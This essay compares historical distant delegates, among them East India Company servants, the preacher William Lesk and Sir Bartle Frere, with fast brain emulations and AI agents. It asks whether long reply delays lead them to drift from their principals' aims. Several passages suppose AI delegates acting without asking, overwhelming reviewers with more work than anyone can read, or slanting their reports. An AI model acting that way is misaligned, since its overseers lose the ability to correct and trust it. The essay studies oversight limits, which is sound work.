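# Distant agents and fast minds: where the historical comparison holds and where it fails

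## The comparison between distant agents and fast minds

Before the telegraph, a trading company or government that wanted something done on another continent had to send a person and wait. Orders and reports traveled by ship, and in the months between them the person abroad settled most questions alone. Many of these people came to serve ends that their employers had not set. Much more recent writing considers minds that might one day run on computers, many times faster than a human brain. For such a mind, a day's wait for an answer could feel like months or years, and several writers have proposed giving these minds long and important research to do. Whether the history is a good guide to how they would behave depends a good deal on why the people overseas came to serve other ends.

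A few terms apply to both cases. A principal is a person or body that someone or something else acts for. A delegate is whoever or whatever acts for a principal, whether a company servant, a governor or a computer program. Drift is a lasting change that leads a delegate to act on aims, or on interpretations of its instructions, that the principal would reject.

William Methwold was one such distant agent. In 1615 he asked the English East India Company for a post, citing a nine-year apprenticeship with a London merchant, five years' residence in Middelburg, knowledge of Dutch and French, and the ability to keep accounts. The company's leaders made enquiries, were satisfied, and hired him. He was about 26 when he reached Surat, a port in western India where the company's house had twelve English residents in early 1616. The voyage to or from London took about half a year, so he had to wait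 at least a year for an answer to any question he sent home. His employers could judge his conduct only from letters, accounts, and what returning men told them.

As an example of a fast mind, suppose engineers have scanned a careful researcher's brain and built an emulation, a computer program that reproduces the brain closely enough to think and act as the researcher would. It runs at 1,000 times human speed. Its principals, a small team at a laboratory, have given it a hard technical problem and told it to write when it needs guidance. It writes on Monday morning. The team disagrees about the message and replies on Tuesday morning, by which time the emulation has lived through 2.7 years.

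The arithmetic is a single multiplication. Call the hours of experience that a fast mind has in one ordinary hour its speed ratio. The subjective delay, meaning how long a wait for a reply feels to the delegate, is then:

subjective delay = real wait × speed ratio

At a speed ratio of 1,000, an hour's wait would feel like 1,000 hours, or about 42 days, and a day's wait would feel like 1,000 days. Methwold's shortest possible exchange of letters with London took a year, so the real wait that would feel as long to a fast mind is one year divided by the speed ratio.

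| Speed ratio | One-hour wait feels like | One-day wait feels like | One-week wait feels like | Real wait that feels like one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a human being) | 1 hour | 1 day | 1 week | 1 year |
| 5 | 5 hours | 5 days | 5 weeks | 73 days |
| 100 | 4.2 days | 100 days | 1.9 years | 3.7 days |
| 1,000 | 42 days | 2.7 years | 19 years | 8.8 hours |

The length of the wait depends heavily on the speed ratio. A supervisor who leaves the office at six and answers at nine the next morning keeps a 1,000-times emulation waiting for 625 days of its own time, well beyond the year that Methwold had to allow. A 5-times emulation waits about three days, an ordinary office delay. The formula also assumes that the mind keeps running while it waits. Whoever controls the computer could instead pause an emulation until the reply was ready, which nobody could do with Methwold.

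### Where the idea of fast researchers comes from

The appeal of such minds is that they might provide more time for safety work. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, imagined an arms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. One side may be months or years ahead. Salamon noted that the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build an atomic bomb. If the leading side had emulations first, and enough hardware to run them at a hundred or a thousand times human speed, a four-year lead could give them up to four thousand years to design careful safety measures.

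At the top speed, a thousand times human speed, the four-year lead comes to four thousand subjective years, and at a hundred times it comes to four hundred. In either case, the people who hold the lead live through only four years. If they answered their emulations once a day, they would send about 1,460 replies, which at the top speed would arrive 2.7 subjective years apart. The delegates would therefore spend almost all of the extra time with each other, away from their principals. Salamon mentioned the danger briefly, remarking that an emulation whose feelings had changed could reboot from a saved copy, and joking that Big Brother might use the same trick to keep its goals fixed.

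David Dalrymple, a researcher who goes by davidad, later put forward a plan to produce emulations of people before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed it with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and their host, who writes as jacobjacob, in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023). The host described its promise in terms close to Salamon's. Other plans try to make alignment researchers (people who work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) more productive, while this one would run them faster. Davidad roughly estimated that scanning one brain in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. The cost would fall to about $3 billion if a much faster X-ray method captured enough detail.

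Readers of the dialogue disagreed about how much the extra time would help. One thought that a community of unenhanced researchers could solve alignment in a hundred years, if a solution exists. Another expected the same community to settle on a plausible-sounding non-solution and kill everyone at the end of the century. A group that spends a century with little outside criticism is exposed to both honest mistakes and drift, and its principals might find it hard to tell them apart.

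Davidad added that emulations made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Even with that solved, he did not think the plan would save the world, which was part of why he had stopped pursuing it. A mind that cannot form memories cannot undergo lasting change, so it cannot drift, but it also cannot spend centuries building on its own results. The worry about drift applies to emulations that can learn, and those are the only ones that could deliver what Salamon described.

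### Slower, dearer and later

The most detailed recent estimate is far less dramatic. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (djbinder, 2026) estimates that one emulation would use 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100-class chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at up to about five times human speed.

The need to keep so many chips in step limits the simulation's speed. A simulation of neurons has to advance in ticks of about a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and every chip must finish one tick before any can start the next. Each tick can take 100 microseconds of real time at human speed, 20 at five times human speed, and only 10 at ten times. By djbinder's calculation, each chip needs about 11 microseconds to update its share of the neurons, so ten times human speed is out of reach for a machine of this size. Past a hundred times, the time available for a tick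 is about as long as a single message takes to travel between chips and back. A ratio of 1,000 would leave a tenth of a microsecond per tick. That would require a quite different kind of hardware, which has not been shown to be impossible but which nobody has designed.

With these numbers, the four-year lead in Salamon's example becomes twenty years for the emulated researcher. Running one such researcher without a break for those four years would cost about $1.4 billion at a mid-range $40,000 an hour. Twenty years is still a long time to work in odd surroundings, and people have changed a great deal in less. But the wait for replies would hardly matter. Principals would have to leave a letter unanswered for 73 days before the emulated researcher's wait matched Methwold's, and a delay that long would be the laboratory's own fault.

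When the first human emulation arrives matters as much as how fast it runs. djbinder put human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and quoted Max Schons, who wrote *Building Brains on a Computer* for Asimov Press. Schons guessed that a first human model would come in the late 2040s, but said it could take 20 to 50 years longer. djbinder thinks AGI will probably arrive within five to ten years. Even with AGI's help, a first emulation would take about another year, because neurons grown in a dish take months to mature and brain tissue takes weeks to prepare, however clever the scientist. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, gives another reason to expect AGI to come first. A project that solved only part of the problem would probably give AI developers useful ideas well before it produced a human emulation.

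If that is right, the first fast delegates will be AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps with little supervision. The comparison with Surat must then cover them too, but it fits them less neatly. People disagree about whether an AI agent has any experience to count. The nearest substitute for its speed ratio is the number of hours a person would need to do what the agent does in one hour, and that number varies by task. An agent may also do nothing between sending a question and receiving the answer, in which case the wait has no length for it. The comparison still applies in that an agent can take a very large number of steps between human checks, and could depart from what its principals meant at any of them.

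### The argument and its weak joints

Written out, the case for expecting trouble has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Delegates who worked under long delays often drifted.
2. Certain features of their situation caused the drift.
3. Fast minds share those features.
4. So fast minds will probably drift.

The comparison needs a reason to think that the long wait for an answer caused what went wrong in Surat. Methwold waited a year and the emulation waits for years, but that resemblance alone doesn't show that the same things will go wrong in the computer, or that they will be worse.

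Similarities between two things, however many there are, support a conclusion only if they are relevant to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example. Being the same colour and being congruent obey the same logical rules, so there is a sound formal analogy between swans and line segments. But the fact that swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups gives us no reason to think that congruent line segments do.

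In 1966, Mary Hesse proposed two tests of relevance that suit this comparison. First, the features the two cases share must be causally tied, in the familiar case, to the feature we want to carry over. Second, the new case must not be known to lack any essential property or causal link of the familiar one. Physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid, and that comparison failed Hesse's second test once they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this test is weak because what counts as essential depends on how the comparison is used. Boxes differ from rectangles in many basic ways, but the fact that a square encloses the most area of any rectangle with the same perimeter is still a fair reason to guess that a cube encloses the most volume of any box with the same surface area.

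Paul Bartha's 2010 account deals with this by starting from the mechanism. The first step is to explain how the known features are connected with the outcome in the familiar case. Bartha calls this connection the prior association. The next step is to ask whether the same connection could hold in the new case, or whether a feature it depends on is missing there. He calls this the potential for generalization. Applying this to distant delegates means taking the causes of drift one at a time. If some servants went astray because they could make a fortune in the local market, we need to ask whether an emulation has anything to buy, sell or keep. We also need to ask who is around the emulation, if other servants went astray because they had come to depend on the people around them.

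It also means that some differences between two cases can strengthen an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and the planetary scientist Christopher McKay argued from this that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does today. But because cold hinders life, ancient Mars is the better candidate.

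The company's house in Surat had its own equivalents of the cold, conditions that held back drift. The English there were supposed to eat, pray and work as one household, a fleet brought fresh countrymen every year, and a man who hoped to go home had a reputation to protect. An emulation alone in a computer may have none of these. If so, it resembles Methwold less and may be more likely to drift. Other differences make drift less likely. For example, the emulation may have no chance to trade privately, as company servants did overseas on their own account. Merely listing the ways a computer differs from an Indian port therefore does not show which way the prediction should move.

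The third premise is much stronger for emulations than for AI agents. John Norton, another philosopher of science, holds that an analogy is only as good as the facts that make the two cases instances of one regularity. Galileo could infer mountains on the moon from points of light ahead of the advancing sunlight because shadows form there as they do on earth. An emulation and a company servant share such a regularity in human psychology. If loneliness or flattery changed the servant, a faithful copy of a human brain should be susceptible to them too. An AI agent may have picked up some of the same susceptibilities from the human writing it learned from, but nothing in its construction guarantees this. Anyone who extends the argument to AI agents has to make the case for each cause separately.

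The conclusion also uses the word "probably". An analogy can raise the probability of a claim or, more modestly, show that the claim deserves investigation. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that since the other planets resemble the earth in several ways, it was not unreasonable to think them inhabited. Susan Stebbing later found this suggestive, given how little Reid was claiming, but John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because so much that might matter about the planets was unknown. Nobody has yet observed a fast emulation for even an hour, let alone a subjective century. By Mill's standard, that ignorance weighs heavily against any confident forecast, including one that all will be well.

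### Did distant delegates often drift?

All of this assumes the first premise, and the evidence for it is weaker than its familiarity suggests. Histories of empire are full of servants who enriched themselves and governors who made private wars, but a clerk who kept honest books at a remote post for twenty years and then retired gives a historian very little to write about. This can make drift look much more common than it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 delegates in 1,000 drift, that half of them leave a memorable story, and that only one in fifty of the others does. The record would then contain 50 delegates who drifted and 18 who didn't. A reader would conclude that about three in four drifted, when the true figure was one in ten.

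Scholars of the chartered companies, the trading firms to which European states granted overseas monopolies, may have judged the companies' agents before measuring how opportunistic they were. According to an award abstract from the National Science Foundation, the secondary literature was almost unanimous that a company's agents were its worst enemies, but little archival work had examined how much opportunism there was.

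Selection can also hide misconduct. A servant who traded on the side took care to hide it from London, and the most skilful left no trace. Even when an accusation reached London, the principals could not always tell whether to believe it. In 1617 the company's men in Surat sent home their preacher, William Lesk, with signed statements accusing him of drunkenness and attempted murder, among other things. Lesk denied everything in person, and many of the company's leaders were inclined to doubt the charges.

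The surviving papers of an older group of merchants are hard to turn into a rate of drift. In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) defended his account of Jewish merchants who worked through distant agents around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. The evidence comes from a synagogue in Fustat, in Egypt, where people deposited old papers without any system. Of the 818 documents concerning known traders, most are letters between merchants and agents, and only 26 are court documents. Greif argues that merchants kept agents honest through reputation, since an agent who cheated stood to lose business with the whole community. He counts only four lawsuits over agency in the Jewish courts among the sources that his critics cite. Those critics, Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, reply that the papers can't be used to measure how much the law mattered because of selection in what survived.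 Greif is more convincing on several of the particular letters in dispute. But the shortage of lawsuits is weak evidence of how often agents drifted, because agents might have been honest or good at hiding what they did, or merchants might have punished them without going to court.

The best evidence against treating drift as the normal result of distance is the Hudson's Bay Company, which operated in northern Canada. In *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, Carlos and Nicholas (1990) disputed the view that slow communication had made it impossible for such companies to control their managers. They argued that the Hudson's Bay Company understood the problem and addressed it through its employment contracts, its control systems and the social life of its posts. In *Managing the Manager*, Carlos and Nicholas (1993) built a model of the company's position, calibrated it to company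 records, and concluded that agency was a potential problem for chartered companies but that this one had control of its managers.

*Employee Opportunism in Two Early Modern British Trading Companies*, a thesis that compares the same company with the East India Company, is less favorable. It concludes that the distant employees of both more often looked to their own circumstances and interests than to their employer's. Both findings can be true, because Carlos and Nicholas asked whether managers were under control, and a company can control its managers while many of its employees disobey orders and trade a few furs for themselves.

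Self-interest also differs from drift, and this seems to me the more serious gap in the premise, since most of the historical evidence concerns what delegates did and very little shows whether they had changed. A man who sailed for India meaning to get rich, and did, had not drifted, whether or not his principals had understood his motives. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, found that private trade, together with the threat of dismissal, made the company's contracts work, so some of what looks like betrayal was part of the bargain. The makers of an emulation would presumably choose someone they trusted, and they would need to know how often trustworthy people stop being so. The company records describe individual careers but don't provide that rate.

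Self-serving conduct was common enough that companies spent money and thought on preventing it, with varying success. The Hudson's Bay Company also had to govern its posts across an ocean by slow letters. If it still kept control of its managers, slow letters alone cannot have been enough to make a company lose control.

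## Reply delay, time away and a different environment

A company servant posted to Surat waited a long time for replies to his letters. He also spent years away from home, in a city of about 200,000 people where he lived by permission of the Mughal authorities and did much of his business through local brokers. Sea travel imposed the wait, the years away and the foreign city together, so the record seldom shows their separate effects. A fast mind could face a long wait for replies without the years away or the unfamiliar surroundings.

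A fast mind experiences a long wait for replies, as a distant agent did, provided that it keeps running while it waits. It can also spend years away from its principals. A delegate's time away is the total experience it has gathered since it last lived among them. For an emulation that never pauses, this is the real time since it started multiplied by the speed ratio. At a ratio of 1,000, one week of real time amounts to 19 years away, almost as long as Methwold's whole career with the company.

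Answering an emulation's messages quickly shortens its wait for replies but doesn't reduce the years it spends away. Suppose the laboratory has someone available day and night to answer every message within six minutes. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would then wait up to about four days for a reply, which is tolerable, but after a week it would still have been away for 19 years. Pausing it during every wait would eliminate the delay it experiences, but it would still accumulate years of experience while working.

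In Surat, Methwold lived among Persian, Armenian and Turkish merchants, and among Jains, Parsis and Muslims, all with purposes of their own. Running an emulation faster does not give it such company, and whoever runs it decides whether it has any. So if a servant changed because of the people he met in Surat, his case bears on emulations only if someone gives them similar company. An AI agent working on the open internet may meet plenty of strangers even if it runs slowly.

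The wait also has a different cause. In Methwold's day nearly all of it was sailing time, and a week of argument among the directors added about two percent to a year's exchange of letters. A message to an emulation arrives almost at once, and the delay comes from people reading, disagreeing and sleeping. The telegraph eventually solved the older problem by making messages travel faster, but faster messages don't shorten the time people take to decide. Only supervisors who ran at the delegate's own speed could answer without a delay that felt long to the delegate.

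### Orders that go stale at one end

Time passed at the same rate in London and Calcutta. An order from London was based on news that was months old, and it took months more to arrive. By then a local ruler might have died, or the government in London might have made peace with the enemy it had told its officers to fight. Some empires authorized their officials to refuse an order that no longer fit the circumstances.

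The emulation that writes on Monday and hears back on Tuesday lives through 2.7 years while it waits. In the laboratory only a day has passed, and the same people want the same things for the same reasons. The emulation may have asked whether to look for a proof or run a series of tests, then given up both and spent two years on an approach that its message didn't mention. The reply states what the principals currently want, and it is out of date only because the emulation's own knowledge has changed.

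This takes away an excuse that governors could often give for ignoring an order, which was that their masters would have written differently if they had known what had happened since, at home as well as abroad. The emulation can say only that it has learned something, and that may be harder to check. If the merchants in Surat reported that indigo had become expensive, the captain of the next ship could confirm it. Much of what the emulation has learned comes from its own thinking, so anyone who wants to confirm it has to follow that thinking.

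The asymmetry also affects which instructions last. Over the four-year lead that Salamon imagined, the principals' aims would have four years to change, while an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through four thousand. An instruction about aims could therefore match what the principals wanted for almost the whole of the work, although the emulation would have to keep interpreting it as they meant it. An instruction about methods might be obsolete within hours by the principals' clock.

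All of this is weaker when the work depends on the outside world. If the emulation needs the result of an experiment on living cells, it has to wait for them to grow, and a week of growth is 19 years of its time. Meanwhile, it can add to its knowledge only by reasoning from the evidence it already has.

### More work than anyone can read

A delegate that runs at 100 times human speed without pause does 2,400 hours of human work in a day. A reviewer works eight hours a day, so a single reviewer would have to check 300 hours of work every hour. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, the laboratory needs 30 reviewers for each delegate, and more to cover weekends.

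The problem also arises at lower speeds. At five times human speed, roughly djbinder's estimated limit for a first emulation, the delegate does 120 hours of work a day, or 15 for each hour of review. The wait for a reply hardly matters at that speed, so slower hardware would remove most of the trouble with delay but leave much of this problem.

I know of no close historical match for a fast researcher. The twelve English residents of Surat worked at the same pace as the men who read their letters, and much of what they achieved came home as cargo the company could weigh and sell. An owner with 300 clerks comes nearer, but clerks work in parallel, and one clerk's mistake mostly stays in his own ledger. A fast researcher's 2,400 hours of work happen in sequence, so a bad assumption in the first hour can carry through all the rest before the reviewer starts.

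AI agents could produce this much work through numbers alone, even if no single agent were very fast. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents search DNA databases for 20 hours, and they find an unknown enzyme. These figures are invented, but they add up to 20,000 agent-hours. A person who spent an hour reviewing each agent-hour would need about ten working years.

Biologists could examine the enzyme itself, so nobody would have to review the search in that way. It would be harder to establish how the agents found it. People might have guided the search closely, or the agents might have taken the idea from somebody's unpublished work, and finding out would mean going back to the record of those 20,000 hours.

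In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) say it still has to be established how many agents an expert can oversee reliably, without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate, and they give no figure. They take the question from research on human managers, which suggests that there won't be a single answer, because the best number depends on the task and on how much the overseer will pay for reliability.

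It also depends on how easily someone can verify the result. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs, which a computer can check whoever wrote them, with open-ended research, which requires either a delegate people already trust or a lot of expensive labor to check. Inventing safety measures for a new kind of mind would be mostly open-ended, so much of what Salamon's researchers did would be the most expensive kind of work to review.

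The same paper borrows from aviation the idea of an authority gradient, a gap in experience or standing wide enough to impair communication. For example, the more experienced party may assume the other knows more than they do and explain too little. The gap in experience between a laboratory and its emulation would widen every day in the emulation's favor. The emulation's reports might then leave out steps its readers needed, even if it didn't intend to hide anything.

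### William Lesk's two reputations

The East India Company had the opposite problem, because it had very little to read. It had taken unusual care in choosing William Lesk, the preacher whom its men in Surat sent home in 1617. Its leaders had him preach to them every Friday through the summer of 1614. They wanted an older man of settled character to set an example to the merchants in Surat. Lesk reached India in August 1615.

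In January 1617 seven of the English in Surat drew up a list of Lesk's offenses. They said he drank alone in his chamber, had paid a prostitute in counterfeit coin, and had struck the chief merchant, Thomas Kerridge, in the face. Kerridge at first agreed not to send the list home if Lesk left quietly. Lesk stayed, horsewhipped an Indian broker, and came after Kerridge with a knife hidden in his clothes. The merchants then put him on a ship and sent the charges home, each signed by the men who could vouch for it.

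Lesk reached Plymouth in late August. Before leaving the ship, he wrote to the company that the merchants were riotous youths who had turned on him because he reproved them. He knew the company already blamed "young green heads" for much of what had gone wrong in the trade. He also accused the ships' captains of private trade, without mentioning about £300 of goods he had brought home himself.

The signed charges did not reach the company's leaders until early October. For more than a month before that, they had only gossip and possibly Lesk's letter. Some of them heard that he was a wrongdoer, others that the merchants had planted a woman in the house to ruin him. When they finally questioned him about the charges, he answered badly, and Thomas Mitford, a merchant who had once worked in Surat and had come home in the same fleet, could confirm part of the story. This was lucky, because without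 a man like Mitford the leaders could have sent their questions to Surat only by letter and would have waited at least a year for answers. They condemned Lesk in private and let him keep his goods.

Slow letters kept Lesk's employers from knowing about his drinking, and then gave him a chance to tell the story first. There's no reason to think they made him drink. Other agents had the same opportunity every time they wrote home. Fassotte (2022), in *Information Management Across a Dispersed Geography*, studied letters between the Dutch East India Company's people in Surat, Batavia and Amsterdam from 1647 to 1650, and concluded that agents shared information to suit their own interests when they could.

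An emulation's principals would be better placed in some ways. They could question it the same day, and they could keep a complete log of its work, which nobody had for Lesk. But a question on Tuesday about something odd on Monday would reach a delegate running 1,000 times faster than a human up to several years later in its own time. Reading the log instead would take thousands of hours.

### Frere and the Zulu War

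So delay can hide misconduct and spoil the principal's judgment. But long waits are among the causes of drift, as the argument's second premise might imply, only if they also change what a delegate does or wants. They might only give an opportunity to someone who was already inclined to act on his own. The Zulu War of 1879 is a good test because the man who started it left a dated record of what he knew and when.

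Lord Carnarvon, the colonial secretary, had sent Sir Bartle Frere to southern Africa as Britain's High Commissioner to unite the region's territories under the British flag. Frere came to see the independent Zulu kingdom as the main obstacle. On December 11, 1878, his envoys delivered an ultimatum to representatives of the Zulu king, Cetshwayo. It gave the king twenty days to make amends for border incidents and thirty in all to accept terms that included breaking up his military system. British troops began to enter Zululand on January 10.

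No telegraph line yet joined London to South Africa. A telegram traveled by wire to an Atlantic island, by ship to Cape Town, and then by wire again to Natal. The dates below come from Martineau's *The Life of Sir Bartle Frere* (1895), a very friendly biography, and from ministers' answers in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

| Message | Sent | Arrived | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram to Frere: London doubts that it can spare more troops | October 12 | November 4 | 23 |
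| Telegram from Frere: the troops are urgently needed | November 5 | November 23 | 18 |
| Letter to Frere: still no troops, and London does not want a Zulu war | November 7 | December 13 | 36 |
| Summary of a letter to Frere: troops are coming, for defense only | November 21 (date of the letter) | December 14 | 23 |
| Letter from Frere: little ground for hoping to avoid a war | December 10 | about January 15 | 36 |

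Frere gave the Zulu king thirty days to submit, and a letter took longer than that to reach London. Whether or not he chose thirty days for that reason, his principals could not read his letters about the ultimatum until the deadline had passed. On December 16, five days after the envoys delivered the ultimatum, a member of Parliament asked about a news agency's report that Frere had issued one. Carnarvon's successor, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, relied on a telegram dated November 19 and replied, according to Hansard, that there was good reason to hope for a peaceful settlement.

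Martineau uses these dates to defend Frere. The letter of November 7 arrived two days after the ultimatum, and Martineau argues that by then Frere could no more withdraw than Wellington could have declined battle on the eve of Waterloo.

I don't find this convincing. London had already written on October 17 that it would send no reinforcements and hoped prudence and "reasonable compromise" would avert a war. Frere had received that letter before the envoys met the Zulus, since he quoted it and disagreed with it in his own letter of December 10. The restriction to defense reached him on December 14, when he still had almost four weeks to extend the deadline. On December 23 he wrote that if the pleas for peace had arrived before he left Cape Town, it was "just possible" that the war might have been put off. He evidently didn't think faster messages would have changed his mind about the need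 for war.

O'Connor goes further in *Sir Bartle Frere and the Anglo-Zulu War of 1879*, arguing that Frere ignored repeated orders and could have stopped or delayed the war. But in the correspondence above, Frere had received only a refusal of troops and a hope for peace before December 11. The clearer limits came after that date, and he disregarded them.

Frere had also been willing to act without permission before his posting. Cope (1995), in *The Origins of the Anglo-Zulu War*, quotes his view, from his years in India, that superiors should praise or blame an officer after he acted and never require him to ask first. In 1873, on a mission to end the slave trade in Zanzibar, Frere threatened the Sultan without authority. The Sultan gave in, and the Cabinet accepted the result. Cope observes that success encouraged Frere's confidence in his own judgment for most of his career.

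This suggests that delay could gradually contribute to a habit of acting without asking. A delegate who can't wait for an answer acts, hears months later that all is well, and is a little less inclined to ask next time. After thirty years, the habit persists even when replies are quick. An emulation that repeatedly had to decide for itself, and was thanked the next morning, might form the same habit in a few weeks of real time. One man's career is weak evidence for this, and many officials with equally slow mail never started a war.

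Frere's approach apparently did change. In India he had opposed wholesale annexation and worked to support friendly local rulers, which Cope finds inconsistent with Frere's conduct toward the Zulus. Cope attributes the difference to the situation Frere met in South Africa and the task Carnarvon had given him. If Cope is right, the assignment and the surroundings changed Frere's policy, and slow mail let him carry it out.

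His principals had changed too. Carnarvon had resigned early in 1878, and by October the Cabinet was worried about Russia and Afghanistan and did not want a third war. Frere was still pursuing an aim that London had set him two years earlier but now valued less. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would hardly ever face this, since its principals would have had only a day or two to change their minds.

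Mail delays do not explain everything London failed to notice. Sir Charles Dilke, who attacked the government over the war in March 1879, told the Commons that the army's own memoranda to the War Office had described four columns advancing on Cetshwayo's capital, which an attentive reader would have recognized as an invasion. By then the government had censured Frere but kept him in his post. Dilke argued that where there was no telegraph, a country's representative had to be someone it trusted completely. Distance had helped Frere start the war, but in May the prime minister still gave the difficulty of communication as a reason to let him open peace talks by himself, telling the Lords that Frere knew enough of the government's views to do so.

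### Manchuria by telegraph

An army can disobey its government even when messages travel quickly. Late in the evening of September 18, 1931, officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force stationed in Manchuria, blew up a short stretch of a Japanese-owned railway outside Mukden, now Shenyang. According to the National Diet Library's *Manchurian Incident of 1931*, the Cabinet in Tokyo at once adopted a policy of not expanding the conflict, but the army kept expanding it.

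News of the fighting travelled within hours. Nelson Johnson, the American minister in China, telegraphed at noon that communication from Mukden had ceased at 3 a.m. that day, when Japanese soldiers were reportedly entering the city (Johnson, 1931). By noon Tokyo time, the Japanese Foreign Office was describing the fighting to the American embassy as a minor clash and promising a peaceful settlement. The embassy's telegram about that conversation, reprinted in *90 years ago today.... (9-18-31)* (2021), reached Washington in about four and a half hours. I have no times for the Cabinet's messages to the army, but the telegraph linked Tokyo with Manchuria and the campaign lasted for months, so the army had ample time to learn what the Cabinet wanted.

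Fast communication did not guarantee accurate information either. On September 24, six days after Japanese officers set the explosion at Mukden, the Japanese government said in a statement reproduced by ibiblio that Japanese railway guards had been attacked there. The government put the blame elsewhere either because it believed the army or because it preferred not to contradict it.

People at the time disagreed about whose policy this was. Johnson told Washington on September 22 that the occupation was apparently long planned and was not the work of minor officials. *Sino-Japanese Peace Negotiations over the Mukden Incident* reports that the Chinese politician Hu Han-min thought a small group of ambitious men in the Kwantung Army had acted without any settled government policy. Both accounts can be largely true, since a few determined officers can plan for a long time. Ten days after the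 explosion, the American chargé in Tokyo, Neville (1931), still distinguished what the Japanese wanted from what "those in control in Manchuria" wanted.

This case is hard to call disobedience because, under Japan's constitution, the army's command answered to the emperor and not to the Cabinet. The officers could therefore tell themselves that the civilians in Tokyo were not their principals. The Cabinet fell, and in 1932 Japan recognized the state that the army had set up. The officers may have drifted or may have held such convictions all along, but either way, quick messages were no use to a Cabinet that could not make the army obey them.

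Manchuria therefore shows that delegates can defy their principals without long reply delays, and the Hudson's Bay Company showed that long delays don't always lead to defiance. Frere's case shows that delays give a delegate time to act before anyone can object and an excuse afterwards. The second premise is safer if we treat slow replies as allowing drift to do damage, and look for the main causes of drift in the delegate's interests, associates and convictions. Two notorious cases can't establish that rule for every delegate, but they are evidence against expecting prompt replies alone to keep a delegate loyal.

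The permission would still give a fast mind a lot of freedom. Letters to Frere were already five weeks behind events when they left London, and an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience about five weeks without supervision during its supervisor's fifty-minute lunch break.

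## Private profit and career ambition

Slow letters gave company servants freedom, and they used much of it to make money. From 1624 to 1698, the East India Company kept a "Black Book" of complaints about its people in Asia. According to Scroll.in, most of the entries concern private trade that broke explicit orders. Others concern drunkenness, embezzlement and desertion.

### From a small salary to a fortune

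Low pay gave company servants a reason to look for other income. *In the shadow of the company* (Nierstrasz, 2008) reports that employees of the Dutch East India Company could barely make ends meet on their basic wages, which the company kept low to have more capital for trade. The English company's salaries were meager too, according to *Merchants and States* (Mentz, 2018), yet educated men applied for even the junior posts. A writer in Madras only copied letters for the governor and his council, but he could hope to go home richer than he had come. The poorly paid posts therefore also attracted people who already planned to make their money some other way.

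Much of that money came from trade between Asian ports, such as buying cotton in Surat to sell in Batavia, now Jakarta. The English company had tried this trade itself but left it to individuals after 1680. A servant who took it up needed transport, money and permits, and his post could help him get all three. *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) describes ships' officers who filled more cargo space than the company allowed them. Some merchants "borrowed" company funds for their own ventures, or traded under tax terms meant only for the company.

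The captains' private trade interfered most with the company's trade. Erikson and Bearman used logs, letters and ledgers to study 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833. A captain ordered to load and come home could earn more by staying in the East and carrying his own goods from port to port in a ship that somebody else paid for. The company leased its ships and owed a fee for every delay. By one estimate, these fees took up to 36 percent of a season's profits. The directors urged "quick despatch" and offered bonuses for punctuality.

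Smuggling reduced the company's profit but left the voyage much as the company had planned it, whereas a captain who stayed on replaced the company's plan with his own. Similarly, a research delegate could spend a few hours on a side interest, with little harm to its principals, or steer the whole project toward that interest.

Making a fortune took time. Elihu Yale, a governor of Madras, made more than £100,000 and told a young merchant in 1709 that it had taken "near 30 years of patience." Few men lived that long in the East. Robert Cowan, the governor of Bombay, remarked in 1733 that one man in 50 lived to return home and that one in ten of those brought a fortune, or one in 500 overall. His estimate was casual but not absurd. Erikson and Bearman give death rates of 15 to 20 percent per sailing season, and at 15 percent a year a man would have about one chance in 50 of surviving 24 years.

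It's harder to say whether making money changed anyone. Falck, who became the Dutch governor of Ceylon in 1765, had friends in Batavia who mocked his principles and told him these would vanish like snow in the sun once he could make real money. They evidently regarded such a change as normal. Falck tried to convince his protector in Holland that his friends were wrong, and listed the payments he thought a governor could properly take. Nierstrasz reports Falck's account, but an ambitious man would have told his patron the same thing whether or not they were right.

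### How private trade tied servants to the company

Private trade also gave the company a hold on the people who practiced it. Hejeebu, who credits private trade and the threat of dismissal with making the English company's contracts work, found that salaries and the bonds servants posted before they left did little. The trade depended on company resources, so a servant who lost his post could lose much of his business with it. A simplified calculation shows the difference this makes:

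expected cost of misconduct = chance of dismissal × yearly income lost × years it would have lasted

Suppose, with invented figures, that a servant earns £20 a year in salary and £300 from trade that depends on his post. He expects ten more years of both, and he has an even chance of losing his post if he steals from the company's warehouse. If he had only the salary, the expected cost of stealing would be £100. With the trade it is £1,600, so he would expect to lose money by stealing goods worth £500.

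The threat weakens as a servant's time overseas runs out. In his last year, the same servant risks only £160. A high death rate also weakens the threat for young men, because someone with a 15 percent chance of dying each year can expect only six or seven more years, however long he plans to stay. The threat also gives a servant no reason to stop trading, and he may still put his own cargo first whenever he can do so unnoticed.

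The directors knew about much of this. Edward Harrison, a director who had made his own fortune in India, wrote to a servant in 1726 that "in strictness I ought not to know" about the man's forbidden trade. Harrison thought private trade made the company stronger. Erikson and Bearman find that the captains' detours helped the company in the long run by linking separate Asian markets, but they reject the idea that the directors, whose letters are full of complaints about late ships, planned this. So a director might privately tolerate conduct that the company's letters condemned.

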